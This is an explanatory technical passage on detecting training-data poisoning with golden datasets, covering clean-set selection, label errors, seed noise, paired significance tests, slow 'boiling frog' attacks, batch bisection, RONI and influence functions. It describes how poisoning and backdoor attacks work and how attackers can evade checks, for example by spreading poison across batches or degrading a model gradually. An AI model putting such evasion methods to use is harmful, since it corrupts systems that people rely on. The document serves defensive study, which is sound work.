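Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, rests on the idea that a model trained only on clean data will do badly on poisoned data. It looks for a way to divide the data so that a model trained on one part has the highest possible loss on the other, where loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. Trying every division would take far too long, so the method approximates:

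1. A classifier trains on all the data for one pass.
2. A second, very small network gives each example a weight between 0 and 1, based on the classifier's loss on it. A high weight assigns the example mostly to the training part, and a low one mostly to the other part.
3. For each batch of data, the classifier makes a trial update using these weights. The small network then adjusts itself to raise the loss on the low-weight examples, and the classifier makes its real update with the new weights.
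4. The program repeats the process with different random seeds, which produces several pairs of networks, called sifters.
5. It randomly crops, rotates, flips and blurs each image, has every sifter weight a different version, and averages the weights. The images with the highest averages in each class form the clean set.

For each of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned. It also succeeded when attackers who knew the method added noise to disguise their images. The five defences worked about as well with its selections as with sets known to be clean.

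Meta-Sift assumes that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones in every class, and it can reliably select only about 5% of the data. Zeng and colleagues tested it only on images. The images it gives the highest weights are probably typical ones, while a team building a golden dataset needs rare cases. A clean majority in a class also does not guarantee one in every subgroup. The attacks that Jagielski and colleagues studied can add enough false labels to outnumber the true ones in a subgroup, and Meta-Sift might then mistake the poisoned examples for clean ones. Its output is better used as a shortlist for people to check.

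Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, also argue that finding a few clean examples is easier than finding all the poisoned ones. Their method starts with images that stay in the largest cluster of their class, with the same neighbours, through several layers of a network, and then expands this small core. It too assumes that poisoned images are a minority in each class. They also warn that a clean set may not be enough for detectors to work when developers take a ready-made network and train only its last layers. In this setting, they gave two detectors 1,000 clean images each and tested them against two standard backdoor attacks. One detector found none of the poisoned images, and the other found 32% in one attack and 23% in the other.

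### Ordinary label errors

Test sets can contain wrong labels even when nobody has attacked them. Northcutt and colleagues examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. A program flagged labels that conflicted strongly with a trained model's predictions. Five workers then checked each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was checked. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. They estimated an average error rate of at least 3.3%, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of quick drawings.

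For ImageNet, this method gave an estimate of 6%. Experts then reviewed images that the program had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. More than half of the problem images in this unflagged group showed two of the classes, so their official labels were incomplete but not false. Excluding these images lowers the estimate to about 9%. Volkov and colleagues relabelled every image and put the share of wrong labels at about 12%. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class.

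Label errors can exaggerate the gap between two models as well as hide it. On ImageNet's original labels, the image classifier EVA-02 scored 18.8 points more than the language model GPT-5.4. On Volkov and colleagues' corrected labels, which accept any class visible in the image, the gap was 13.7. EVA-02 had trained on ImageNet labels and gained almost nothing from the corrections, while GPT-5.4 gained five points. If a company replaced a model like EVA-02 with one like GPT-5.4, about five points of the apparent drop would come from the labels. The same could happen when a team cleans its training data, because the new model stops repeating old labelling mistakes and so scores lower on a golden dataset that still contains them.

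Label errors matter more in some tests than in others. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels left the overall ranking of 34 models largely unchanged. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first by the old labels fell to 29th by the corrected ones, and the last rose to first. A slice with a high concentration of such errors could therefore put two models in the wrong order. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that scores changed but rankings stayed mostly stable after people re-annotated four sets of images. For programs that turn questions into database queries, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) found only a weak correlation between the rankings before and after correction.

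Teams can also collect label errors by accident when they look for difficult examples. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used 66 image classifiers to select ImageNet photographs. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one common classifier got wrong, and 61% of the 1,892 that all 66 got wrong. A model that gives the right answer to a mislabelled image counts as failing, so a search for failures also turns up bad labels. A team that adds examples because its model failed on them should have people relabel them from scratch.

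The team can use the same effect to check a finished golden dataset with little effort, by running several models on it and re-examining the labels that all of them reject. This won't find every problem. Northcutt and colleagues found problems in 16% of their unflagged images. The models should be trained on data the attacker couldn't reach, because models trained on the poisoned data may agree with a poisoned label.

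## Deciding how large a drop counts as an alarm

Two versions of a model rarely get the same score on a golden dataset, even when every label is right and nobody has tampered with the training data, so the team must decide how large a drop should block a release.

Chance affects the score in two ways. First, the score depends on which examples happen to be in the test, especially when there are few. If a filter recognises 90% of all fake invoices and the team tests it on 50 of them, it will get 45 right on average, but a different 50 might give 42 or 48. The standard deviation measures how far results usually lie from their average. For a model with accuracy *a* and a slice of *n* examples, it is √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With 90% accuracy, that is 4.2 percentage points for 50 examples and 0.7 for 2,000. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that a single answer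 moves the score by about 3 percentage points on a mathematics test of 30 questions.

The other is training-run noise, the variation between models trained on the same data with different random seeds. A seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as the network's starting values and the order of the training examples. Fixing the seed does not always remove the noise. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues trained an image classifier five times with the same starting values and data order. The five models gave identical answers on ordinary processors, but on graphics processors, which most teams use, two models still disagreed on 3.7% of the images. Language models that sample their answers at random add more noise during testing.

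### How much retrained models differ

A model's score can stay the same while many of its answers change. "Predictive churn" is the share of examples on which two models give different answers. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. They could disagree on as few as 1% of the examples, if the weaker model also makes all of the better model's mistakes, or as many as 19%, if they make entirely different mistakes.

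Several groups have measured both kinds of change. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, adapted the language model RoBERTa-large to 13 tasks, using five seeds for each. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, trained small networks to predict the properties of chemicals, drawing a new random sample from the same training data each time. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a large language model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed.

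| Task | Source | Variation in accuracy | Answers that differ between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | standard deviation 0.11 points | 5.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | Bhojanapalli and colleagues | standard deviation 0.11 points | 15.2% |
| Recognising duplicate questions | Zhou and colleagues | standard deviation 0.07 points | 4% |
| Choosing a cause or effect | Zhou and colleagues | standard deviation 12.8 points | 32% |
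| Nine chemistry tasks | Prastalo and Jablonka | average gap of 1.3 to 4.2 points between two runs | 8.0% to 21.8% |
| Greek reasoning questions | Kirouane and Petrocheilos | standard deviation 4.4 points | not reported |

(Zhou and colleagues call their figures variances, but the formula they give is for a standard deviation.)

Training-run noise varies too much for a general figure to be safe to use. The standard deviations in the table range from less than a tenth of a point to nearly 13 points. Scores on individual slices also tend to be noisier than the overall score. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated the last tenth of a language model's training three times with different data. The average over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, while scores on two of the tests varied by more than a point.

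The three runs in the Greek experiments scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect they had been attributing to better data or training methods. In one of their models, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that it recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, while its results on the other two classes stayed the same. A team that saw this collapse in one class would have good reason to suspect targeted poisoning, but the training data had not changed.

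### Measuring the noise on a trusted snapshot

A team can find out how noisy its own training is:

1. Take a snapshot of the training data from before any suspected tampering.
2. Train several models on it with the usual settings, changing only the seed.
3. Run each model on the golden dataset and record the result for every example.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of each slice's score, and note which examples change from run to run.

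The difference between two runs' scores has a standard deviation √2, or about 1.4, times that of a single score, because both runs contribute noise. If a slice's score has a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference has one of about 2.8, so a drop of 3 points between two unpoisoned models is quite ordinary.

Three runs are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to measure it well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points for their standard deviation of 4.4 points. With ten runs, the same calculation gives an interval of 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured value. Even then, a candidate that scores below all ten trusted models is only weak evidence of tampering, since an eleventh untampered model would score lowest one time in eleven.

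Changing only the seed probably understates the noise, because a real candidate also learns from new data. The team can imitate this by drawing a fresh sample from the snapshot for each run, as Prastalo and Jablonka did. If retraining takes too much compute, *Signal and Noise* (2025) suggests measuring how the score varies among the last few saved copies of the model from a single training run. This needs far less, but it can't show how the score would vary with different starting values.

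For some models, the team can estimate the noise without retraining. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points of accuracy, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.15 points. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. The runs had nearly the same underlying quality and had been lucky on different images. A mistake on one image hardly affected the chance of a mistake on another.

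For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derived a simple formula from this behaviour:

standard deviation of the score ≈ √(error rate / 2*n*)

With an error rate of 10%, the formula gives noise of 3.2 points for 50 examples and 0.5 points for 2,000. It predicted the noise very accurately in 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, but it fails when training is unstable or when the test set differs from the training data. When Jordan adapted BERT-large, a language model, to a task 1,000 times, the results varied by 2.24 points, nearly all of it from real differences in quality. Models trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs varied much more in their underlying accuracy on sketches (0.26 points) than on similar photographs (0.03). A golden dataset deliberately contains more rare inputs than the training data, so the second exception may well apply to it, and the formula is best treated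 as a minimum.

### The paired test

Both models answer the same golden examples, so the team can compare them example by example. Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not help decide which model is better, so the team counts only those that the candidate newly gets wrong or newly gets right.

If the two models are equally good on this kind of input, each changed result is as likely to be a new error as a new right answer, like the toss of a fair coin. If the candidate has *b* new errors and *c* new right answers, the *p*-value is the probability of at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses. A small *p*-value means that chance alone would rarely produce so many new errors among the changed results.

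The statistician Quinn McNemar published the idea in 1947. According to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), Dietterich found in 1998 that it compared classifiers better than a test of the difference between two overall scores. In *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues use the exact, one-sided version described here, which tests only for deterioration. They developed it at Amazon to check whether language models had lost accuracy after engineers made them cheaper to run.

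Suppose a candidate newly fails nine examples in a slice of 50 and newly passes one. If each of these ten changes were equally likely to be a failure or a pass, like a coin toss, there would be 1,024 equally likely sequences. Ten of them have exactly nine failures and one has ten, so the probability of at least nine failures, *p*, is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. A team that accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm would block this candidate.

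The slice is part of a golden dataset of 2,000 examples. On the rest of the dataset, the candidate loses 40 correct answers and gains 40 others, which is ordinary churn.

| | The slice | The whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 50 | 2,000 |
| Newly wrong | 9 | 49 |
| Newly right | 1 | 41 |
| Fall in accuracy | 16 points | 0.4 points |
| *p*-value | 0.011 | 0.23 |

The damage is the same in both columns, but in the whole set it is hard to distinguish from the other changes. Two equally good models would produce an imbalance at least this large nearly a quarter of the time.

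Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Kübler and colleagues give the example of two models that are each right about half the time and differ in their results on 10% of the questions. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would overestimate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

The test also allows for training-run noise, provided that the noise behaves as it did in Jordan's stable runs. If one training run in three gets a difficult message wrong, a change from right to wrong between two runs is as likely as a change from wrong to right, which is what the test assumes. But if training is unstable, many similar examples can change together, and the *p*-value will be far too small. In a slice of 50 true statements, the collapse in the Greek model would mean about 34 new errors. With no new right answers, *p* would be less than one in ten billion. The model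 would in fact be worse at recognising true statements, but because of the seed rather than poisoning.

The opposite can happen too. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) tested whether extra training helped a model recognise depression in comments written in Bengali. The model improved in every training run, so the improvement was not due to the random seed. But on a test set of 150 comments, the new model corrected 17 errors and made 9 new ones (two-sided *p* = 0.17). That was too few comments to show that the improvement would hold for others.

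Before treating a drop as a sign of tampering, a team should therefore use the paired test to check whether the choice of examples could explain it. The team should also use the trusted retrainings to check whether the score on the same slice sometimes falls that far with clean data.

### The price of many slices

Testing more slices raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tests 20 slices and each test independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so most unpoisoned candidates would fail.

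The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests. With 20 slices, each *p*-value has to be below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 5%. The nine new errors against one new right answer no longer raise an alarm, because their *p*-value of 0.011 is above 0.0025. It would take twelve new errors against one new right answer, which give a *p*-value of about 0.0017.

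| Newly right | Newly wrong needed with one slice (limit 0.05) | Newly wrong needed with 20 slices (limit 0.0025) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 7 | 12 |
| 2 | 9 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 16 |
| 5 | 13 | 20 |

Severe damage still raises an alarm under the stricter limit. In the spam example, the number of fake invoices that the filter caught fell from 19 to 7 out of 20. The weakest evidence of damage consistent with those counts is 13 new errors and one new right answer, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.0009. But a slice of 20 can't raise an alarm unless the candidate newly fails at least nine examples, a loss of 45 percentage points. Each added slice makes the limit stricter for all the others, which is a reason to test only slices that somebody would profit from attacking.

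Less strict corrections are of limited help to a release gate. Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/20, the next smallest with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its limit. It can raise alarms for more slices than Bonferroni, but the smallest *p*-value still has to meet the Bonferroni limit, so it never blocks a candidate that Bonferroni would have let through. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the *k*th smallest *p*-value with *k* × 0.05/20 and raises an alarm for every slice up to the last one within its limit. Five slices with nine new errors against one would all raise an alarm, since their *p*-value of 0.011 is below 5 × 0.0025. This helps detect an attack that does moderate damage in several slices, but not one confined to a single slice.

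For damage to a single slice, Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test. It measures how lopsided the changes in each slice are, as (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*), and takes the largest value. A computer then randomly relabels every changed result as a loss or a gain, with equal odds, and repeats this thousands of times to count how often the largest value from any slice is at least as high as the observed one. In the example, the affected slice has a value of 8/√10, or 2.53. Suppose the other 80 changes are spread evenly over the remaining 19 slices, so that each has four or five. Even if all five changes in a slice were losses, its value would be only 2.24. Bonferroni corrects for all 20 tests even when most of them could never have raised an alarm. In the max drop test, the other 19 slices cannot reach 2.53, so the *p*-value stays at 0.011 and the team blocks the candidate.

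In simulations by Kübler and colleagues, the max drop test worked best when only one task had deteriorated, while a test on all the examples together worked best when the damage was widespread. A team worried about targeted poisoning would want the max drop test, and could add the other to detect general deterioration.

### How many examples a slice needs

If poisoning makes a model fail on a share *f* of a certain kind of input, a slice of *n* examples contains at least one failure with a probability of

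1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the slice needs 59 examples if the failure rate is 5% and 299 if it is 1%. The number needed is approximately 3/*f*, where *f* is the failure rate. The same rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Kirouane and Petrocheilos checked 1,000 answers from an unadapted model, found none in which it had reasoned in Greek, and concluded that the true rate was at most 0.3%. The examples have to be separate draws from the kind of input the slice represents, so 59 copies of one invoice with different dates don't count as 59 examples.

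Seeing one failure is not enough for the paired test, which needs at least nine if the team has 20 slices and uses the Bonferroni limit. The slice then has to be about five times as large:

| Share of inputs that newly fail | Examples for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Examples for a 95% chance of at least nine |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | about 70 |
| 5% | 59 | about 290 |
| 1% | 299 | about 1,450 |

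The last column is a minimum because it is calculated for a candidate with no new right answers in the slice. A golden dataset of one or two thousand examples can therefore detect large losses in many slices, or small losses in very few.

A team can also set aside must-pass items, examples on which a single error blocks the release. This needs far fewer examples, but it works only if unpoisoned models hardly ever fail on them. When Bhojanapalli and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 classifier, the new model misclassified 2.6% of the images that the old one had classified correctly. With 20 must-pass items that each had this error rate, an unpoisoned candidate would fail at least one about 41% of the time.

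Must-pass items should be examples that every trusted retraining gets right. Even one extra retraining helps identify unstable examples. In Prastalo and Jablonka's experiments, the 30% of examples that looked least stable after one extra retraining accounted for 58% to 100% of later changes. But passing a few runs doesn't prove that an item is stable. An item that one in ten unpoisoned models gets wrong still has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row. If a candidate model fails a single must-pass item, the team can retrain the model with another seed before concluding that something is wrong.

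Kübler and colleagues suggest removing examples whose results are unlikely to change, because these take time to run and seldom help to show that a model has deteriorated. In one large test, they found that the results of 5,604 out of 12,032 questions never changed in ten deliberately noisy runs. Removing such questions makes sense for their purpose, which is to detect the small, scattered errors that come from compressing a model. It is probably a bad idea for detecting poisoning, because an attacker may want to overturn answers that the model has always got right, and noise is a much less likely explanation for an error on one of those.

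### Choosing the baseline

Comparing a model with the previous one can miss a slow attack. Suppose a team retrains its model every week and blocks any candidate that scores more than one point below last week's. An attacker who lowers the score by half a point a week never triggers the block, and after twelve weeks the model has lost six points.

Comparing each new model with a fixed older one makes a gradual decline easier to detect. If accuracy falls by half a point a week, the drop from the original baseline reaches 1.5 points in the third week, which is over the limit. The decline also shows more clearly in the paired test. In a golden dataset of 2,000 examples, half a point is ten right answers. Suppose ordinary churn turns 30 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right in each comparison. Against last week's model, the test then counts 40 losses and 30 gains, with a *p*-value of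 about 0.14. Against the fixed baseline in the third week, it counts 60 losses and 30 gains, and *p* is about 0.001.

Researchers often call gradual poisoning a "boiling frog" attack, after the story of a frog that stays in water as it slowly heats up. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied poisoning of a detector that learns what normal network traffic looks like and treats departures from it as possible attacks. In the slow version of the attack (also described in the same researchers' *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*), the attacker adds a little more misleading traffic before each retraining. Each new detector accepts slightly stranger traffic as normal, so the attacker can go further in the next round.

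*The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2009) applied the idea to systems in which computers estimate the delays between them by exchanging measurements. An attacker who reports many small falsehoods can shift the estimates without reporting one large enough for an anomaly detector to reject.

The attack does not always work. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) looked for sequences of poisoned inputs that would teach a continually retrained detector to overlook one chosen attack without causing false alarms on clean data, and its subtitle describes such detectors as robust. An attacker who avoids those false alarms also leaves a golden dataset's results on normal content unchanged. All these papers concern anomaly detection, so they show how a gradual attack works but not how quickly one would damage a spam filter.

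With a fixed baseline, scores can drop even without poisoning. Legitimate changes accumulate too, because a filter that adapts to this year's mail may get worse at handling last year's. The baseline may also have scored unusually well on one slice by chance. Every later candidate will then look worse on that slice, and retraining the candidate will not remove the difference. The team can reduce this second problem by training several models on the trusted snapshot and choosing one with typical scores on each slice.

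The fixed baseline has to predate the attack, and the team shouldn't replace it on a schedule without first checking for losses. If the team replaced it every twelve weeks, the attacker could lower the score by six points each time. It is best to compare each candidate with both last week's model, which makes a sudden drop easier to see, and the fixed baseline, which reveals a slow decline. Using both comparisons doubles the number of tests, so with 20 slices the Bonferroni limit falls from 0.0025 to 0.00125.

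### Weighing false alarms against missed attacks

The probability that a candidate is poisoned, given an alarm, depends partly on the base rate, which is how often candidates are poisoned. An alarm from a test with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore does not mean that the candidate is 95% likely to be poisoned.

Suppose one candidate in 100 is poisoned in a way that affects the golden dataset. The test catches 80% of these and raises a false alarm for 5% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

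| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Clean | about 50 | about 940 | 990 |

Only 8 of about 58 alarms, or 14%, come from poisoned candidates, so the team has to investigate roughly seven alarms for every attack it catches. If it tested 20 slices without correction, it might catch all ten attacks, but about 64% of the clean candidates would also raise an alarm. With some 630 false alarms, or 63 for each attack, people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

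If each of the seven investigations per attack takes a day and delays an update by a day, the gate is worth having as long as a released attack would do more harm than seven days of work and delay. It probably would for a filter that protects small firms from fake invoices. The team might require a larger drop for a model that sorts holiday photographs, and accept more missed attacks. Nobody knows the real base rate for most systems, so the calculation is worth repeating with one poisoned candidate in 1,000, which would mean that fewer than 2% of the alarms came from poisoning.

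The team can reduce this trade-off by using two limits. A *p*-value below 0.0025 in any slice, or a repeated failure on a must-pass item, blocks the release. If a *p*-value is between 0.0025 and 0.05, someone only has to read the newly failed examples, which takes a few minutes. Nine failed invoices that all name the same bank account would be much more suspicious than nine with nothing in common, even though the *p*-value is the same.

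## Finding the cause of a drop and responding

A drop too large to put down to chance shows that the candidate model is worse than the baseline on some kind of input, but not why. OWASP's *General controls*, an AI security guide from a non-profit foundation, lists attacks, configuration errors and changes in the model's environment as possible causes of a fall in performance. A golden dataset limits the effect of the environment because its examples are frozen. Changes in live traffic can't change the score of an unchanged model, and they can affect a newly trained model's score only through its training data, for example if last month's mail contained hardly any invoices.

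The cause must therefore be in the training data, the code, the random seed, the model file or the golden dataset itself. For most systems, poisoning is probably a less likely explanation than a bug or a labelling mistake.

### Four checks, from cheap to expensive

Suppose again that the old spam filter caught 19 of 20 fake invoices and the new one catches 7. The team can look for the cause in this order:

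1. Check that the golden dataset, the scoring code and the model file are unchanged.
2. Retrain on the same data with new seeds.
3. Retrain with the same code on an older, trusted snapshot of the data.
4. Remove parts of the data, by source or by date, and retrain.

The team checks the files by comparing their hashes with the ones it recorded earlier. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anybody alters a single character. The team also reruns the old filter. If the old filter now catches only 7 invoices too, the fault lies in the set, the scoring code or the software they run on, and the team doesn't need to retrain anything.

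The team should next retrain the filter with three new seeds to check whether the original seed caused the drop. If the retrained filters each catch only 6 to 9 invoices, the seed isn't the cause. If they catch 18 or 19, the team should retrain once more with the original seed. Another low count points to an unlucky seed. A normal count suggests that someone has swapped or altered the model file, although graphics processors can also make two runs with the same seed differ.

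A drop that depends on the random seed may still be the result of an attack. NIST describes an attack in which someone manipulates the randomness used in training to lower the model's accuracy on chosen classes. Weak poisoning may also take effect only with some seeds. The team should therefore check whether models trained on the trusted snapshot ever show the same drop.

Retraining on the old snapshot separates the data from the code. It helps to try the reverse combination as well, with the old code and the new data:

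| New code, old data | Old code, new data | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Drop | The new data |
| Drop | Normal | The new code |
| Normal | Normal | The two together, such as new code that misreads a format found only in the new data |
| Drop | Drop | Something both runs share, such as an updated software library, or two separate faults |

These comparisons are possible only if the team has kept its old versions. OWASP recommends tracking code, configuration, training data and models together, so that developers can troubleshoot and return to an earlier version. A team that saved only its models can compare their scores but can't repeat the training.

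### Searching the data by halves

If the new data caused the drop, the team still has to find out which part did. Suppose the data added since the trusted snapshot arrived in 64 daily batches. Removing one batch at a time could take 63 retrainings. If a single batch is responsible, the team can find it in six by removing half of the remaining candidate batches each time and keeping everything else. If the drop disappears, the harmful batch is in the removed half; otherwise, it is in the other half.

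Here is the search when batch 41 is to blame:

| Round | Suspects | Removed | Drop | Remaining suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–64 | 1–32 | stays | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–64 | 33–48 | disappears | 33–48 |
| 3 | 33–48 | 33–40 | stays | 41–48 |
| 4 | 41–48 | 41–44 | disappears | 41–44 |
| 5 | 41–44 | 41–42 | disappears | 41–42 |
| 6 | 41–42 | 41 | disappears | 41 |

A wrong result in any round sends the search to the wrong batch. If training-run noise makes one retraining in 20 misleading, the chance that all six rounds are correct is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. Training three models in each round and taking the majority result raises that to about 96%, but requires 18 retrainings instead of six.

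The bigger problem is that several batches may cause the drop together. Suppose the fraudsters spread their false reports over eight batches (4, 12, 20 and so on up to 60), and any three of these are enough to spoil the filter. In the first round the team removes batches 1 to 32. Four poisoned batches remain, so the drop stays, and the team wrongly clears the removed half and puts it back. Every later round also includes at least four poisoned batches, so the drop never disappears. The team therefore always blames the half it kept and ends up with batch 64, which contains no false reports.

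The search can also stop too early. Suppose batches 10 and 50 hold 700 false reports each, and the filter goes wrong only after about 1,000. The search leads to batch 10, and removing that batch restores the score. But the 700 reports in batch 50 are still there, so the fraudsters need only about 300 more to make the filter go wrong again.

The team can catch both problems in the first round by removing each half of the batches in turn. If a single batch caused the drop, the drop disappears in exactly one of the two tests. If the drop remains in both tests or disappears in both, more than one batch is involved and the team should use a method other than halving.

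*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2022) shows how redundant an attack can be. The researchers put 50 poisoned images, each marked with a trigger, among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. Removing up to half of the training data at random did not weaken the model's preference for the attacker's wrong answer. That preference faded only when they kept somewhere between 50% and 10% of the data.

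Their remedy is to train many models on random subsets of very different sizes. For each batch, user or single example, they estimate the average marginal effect, which is the average change in the model's behaviour when that item joins a random subset:

average marginal effect = average of (result with the item − result without it)

In practice, researchers record which items each model was trained on and how strongly it gave the wrong answer, rather than training a pair of models for every item. They then fit a regression that estimates all the effects at once and sets most of them to zero. To decide how large an estimate must be before they blame an item, they add dummy items that cannot have had any effect. The number of models needed grows with the number of items that caused the wrong answer, but only slowly with the number of items being checked.

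| Task | Suspects | Poisoned | Models trained | Accused items that were poisoned | Poisoned items found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 3,578 users | 10 | about 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5,025 web sources | 5 | about 740 | 100% | 78.0% |
| Product reviews | 1,000 users | 11 | about 2,600 | 99.0% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 49,970 images | 20 | about 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |

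(The numbers of models follow from the formula that Lin and colleagues give. For the photographs from ImageNet and the reviews, they adapted an existing model to each subset, which is cheaper than starting afresh.)

The method rarely flags clean sources, but it misses some poisoned ones. Training the models takes a lot of compute, though a team can reuse them to investigate any number of failed examples. Grouping the sources reduces the number of models needed. In another test, the researchers sorted 300,000 reviewers by time into 300 groups of 1,000 and poisoned two of the groups. With 1,500 models, they first found the two groups and then 60% of the poisoned reviewers inside them, with almost no false positives. The ungrouped search found none with the same number of models.

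### Testing one example at a time

The same idea of training with and without something can apply to a single training example. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, called their version Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. (NIST's 2025 report expands the letters as "Region of Non-Interest", but it means the same method.)

SpamBayes is a free filter that learns a spam score for each word from the messages it has seen. In a dictionary attack, spam containing tens of thousands of ordinary words teaches the filter to block legitimate mail. In one version of the attack, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail when these messages made up 1% of the training data.

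For each email under suspicion, RONI works as follows:

1. Draw 20 messages for training and 50 for validation at random from the existing pool.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the suspect email.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat this with five random draws and average the results.
5. Discard the email if it does too much harm.

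Nelson and colleagues tried this on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven kinds of dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions each. Every dictionary-attack email lowered the number of correctly recognised legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam never lowered it by more than 4.4. Any limit between the two figures catches all the attack emails without a false alarm.

The test works because the training sets are tiny. One email among 21 can change a filter noticeably, while one among 10,000 hardly can. This is also why even ordinary spam did some harm. About half of the 50 validation messages were legitimate, so a loss of 4.4 is roughly one in six of them, and 6.8 is more than a quarter. The researchers called the experiment preliminary, and the gap between the two groups might narrow with more varied mail.

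RONI failed against the paper's other attack, which targets one future message. For example, a contractor who wants to stop a rival's bid from arriving might send spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's verdict changed for 60% of the targets. RONI could not tell the attack emails from ordinary spam because they affect a message that nobody has received yet and have little effect on how the filter classifies the validation messages. Researchers later tested RONI against StingRay, another targeted attack.

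Nelson and colleagues drew their validation messages from the same pool as the training data. A team with a golden dataset could use trusted examples instead and count errors only in the slice that dropped. Nelson and colleagues did not test whether this would catch false "not spam" reports about invoices, because every attack email in their experiment was labelled "spam". The small training sets would also need some correctly labelled invoices. Otherwise the filter would not have learned to classify invoices, and a false report could not make it worse at doing so.

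Checking each email takes ten small training runs. That is fast enough for a filter that counts words, but far too slow for a large neural network with millions of training examples.

### Tracing errors without retraining

Data attribution estimates which training examples shaped a particular answer. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes two kinds of method. One searches the training data for exact or near-exact matches with the model's output. The other estimates how much each example influenced the model, so it can also find influential examples that the model did not copy.

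A team can start with an even simpler step than either, which is to take the invoices that the new filter misses, find the training messages most similar to them, and read their labels. If hundreds of near-identical invoices are labeled "not spam", the team may have found the cause.

When the link is less obvious, influence functions can help. They use gradients, which describe how the model's error on an example would change if each of its internal numbers changed slightly. For a training example *z* and a golden example *t*, the estimate is

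change in loss on *t* if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) *g*ₜ · *H*⁻¹*g*_z

Here *g*ₜ and *g*_z are the two gradients, *n* is the number of training examples, and *H* is a table of numbers that describes how the gradients change near the trained model. A negative result means the model would probably do better on *t* without *z*, so *z* is suspect. This happens, roughly, when training on *z* pushes the model away from the right answer to *t*.

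The table *H* has a row and a column for every internal number, so a model with 400 million of them would need 160 quadrillion entries. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) avoids building this table by using an approximation called DataInf, which calculates the influences in under an hour on one graphics processor for text-summarising models of that size. The researchers averaged each training example's influence over 1,000 clean documents, ranked the examples by the size of that average, and passed the top 20% to a second filter that examined their meaning.

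A fifth of the training data is only a rough shortlist. Averaging over all the clean documents may also dilute the effect of targeted poisoning, as the aggregate score does. A team that already knows which golden examples have started to fail can calculate the influence on just those examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) found in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that standard influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removing training examples. The problem is worst when a model has about as many parameters as training examples, or more, which is common in modern networks. Their corrected version predicts the effect more accurately with little extra computation. They also constructed simple poisoning attacks that detection based on the standard version would miss and the corrected version would catch.

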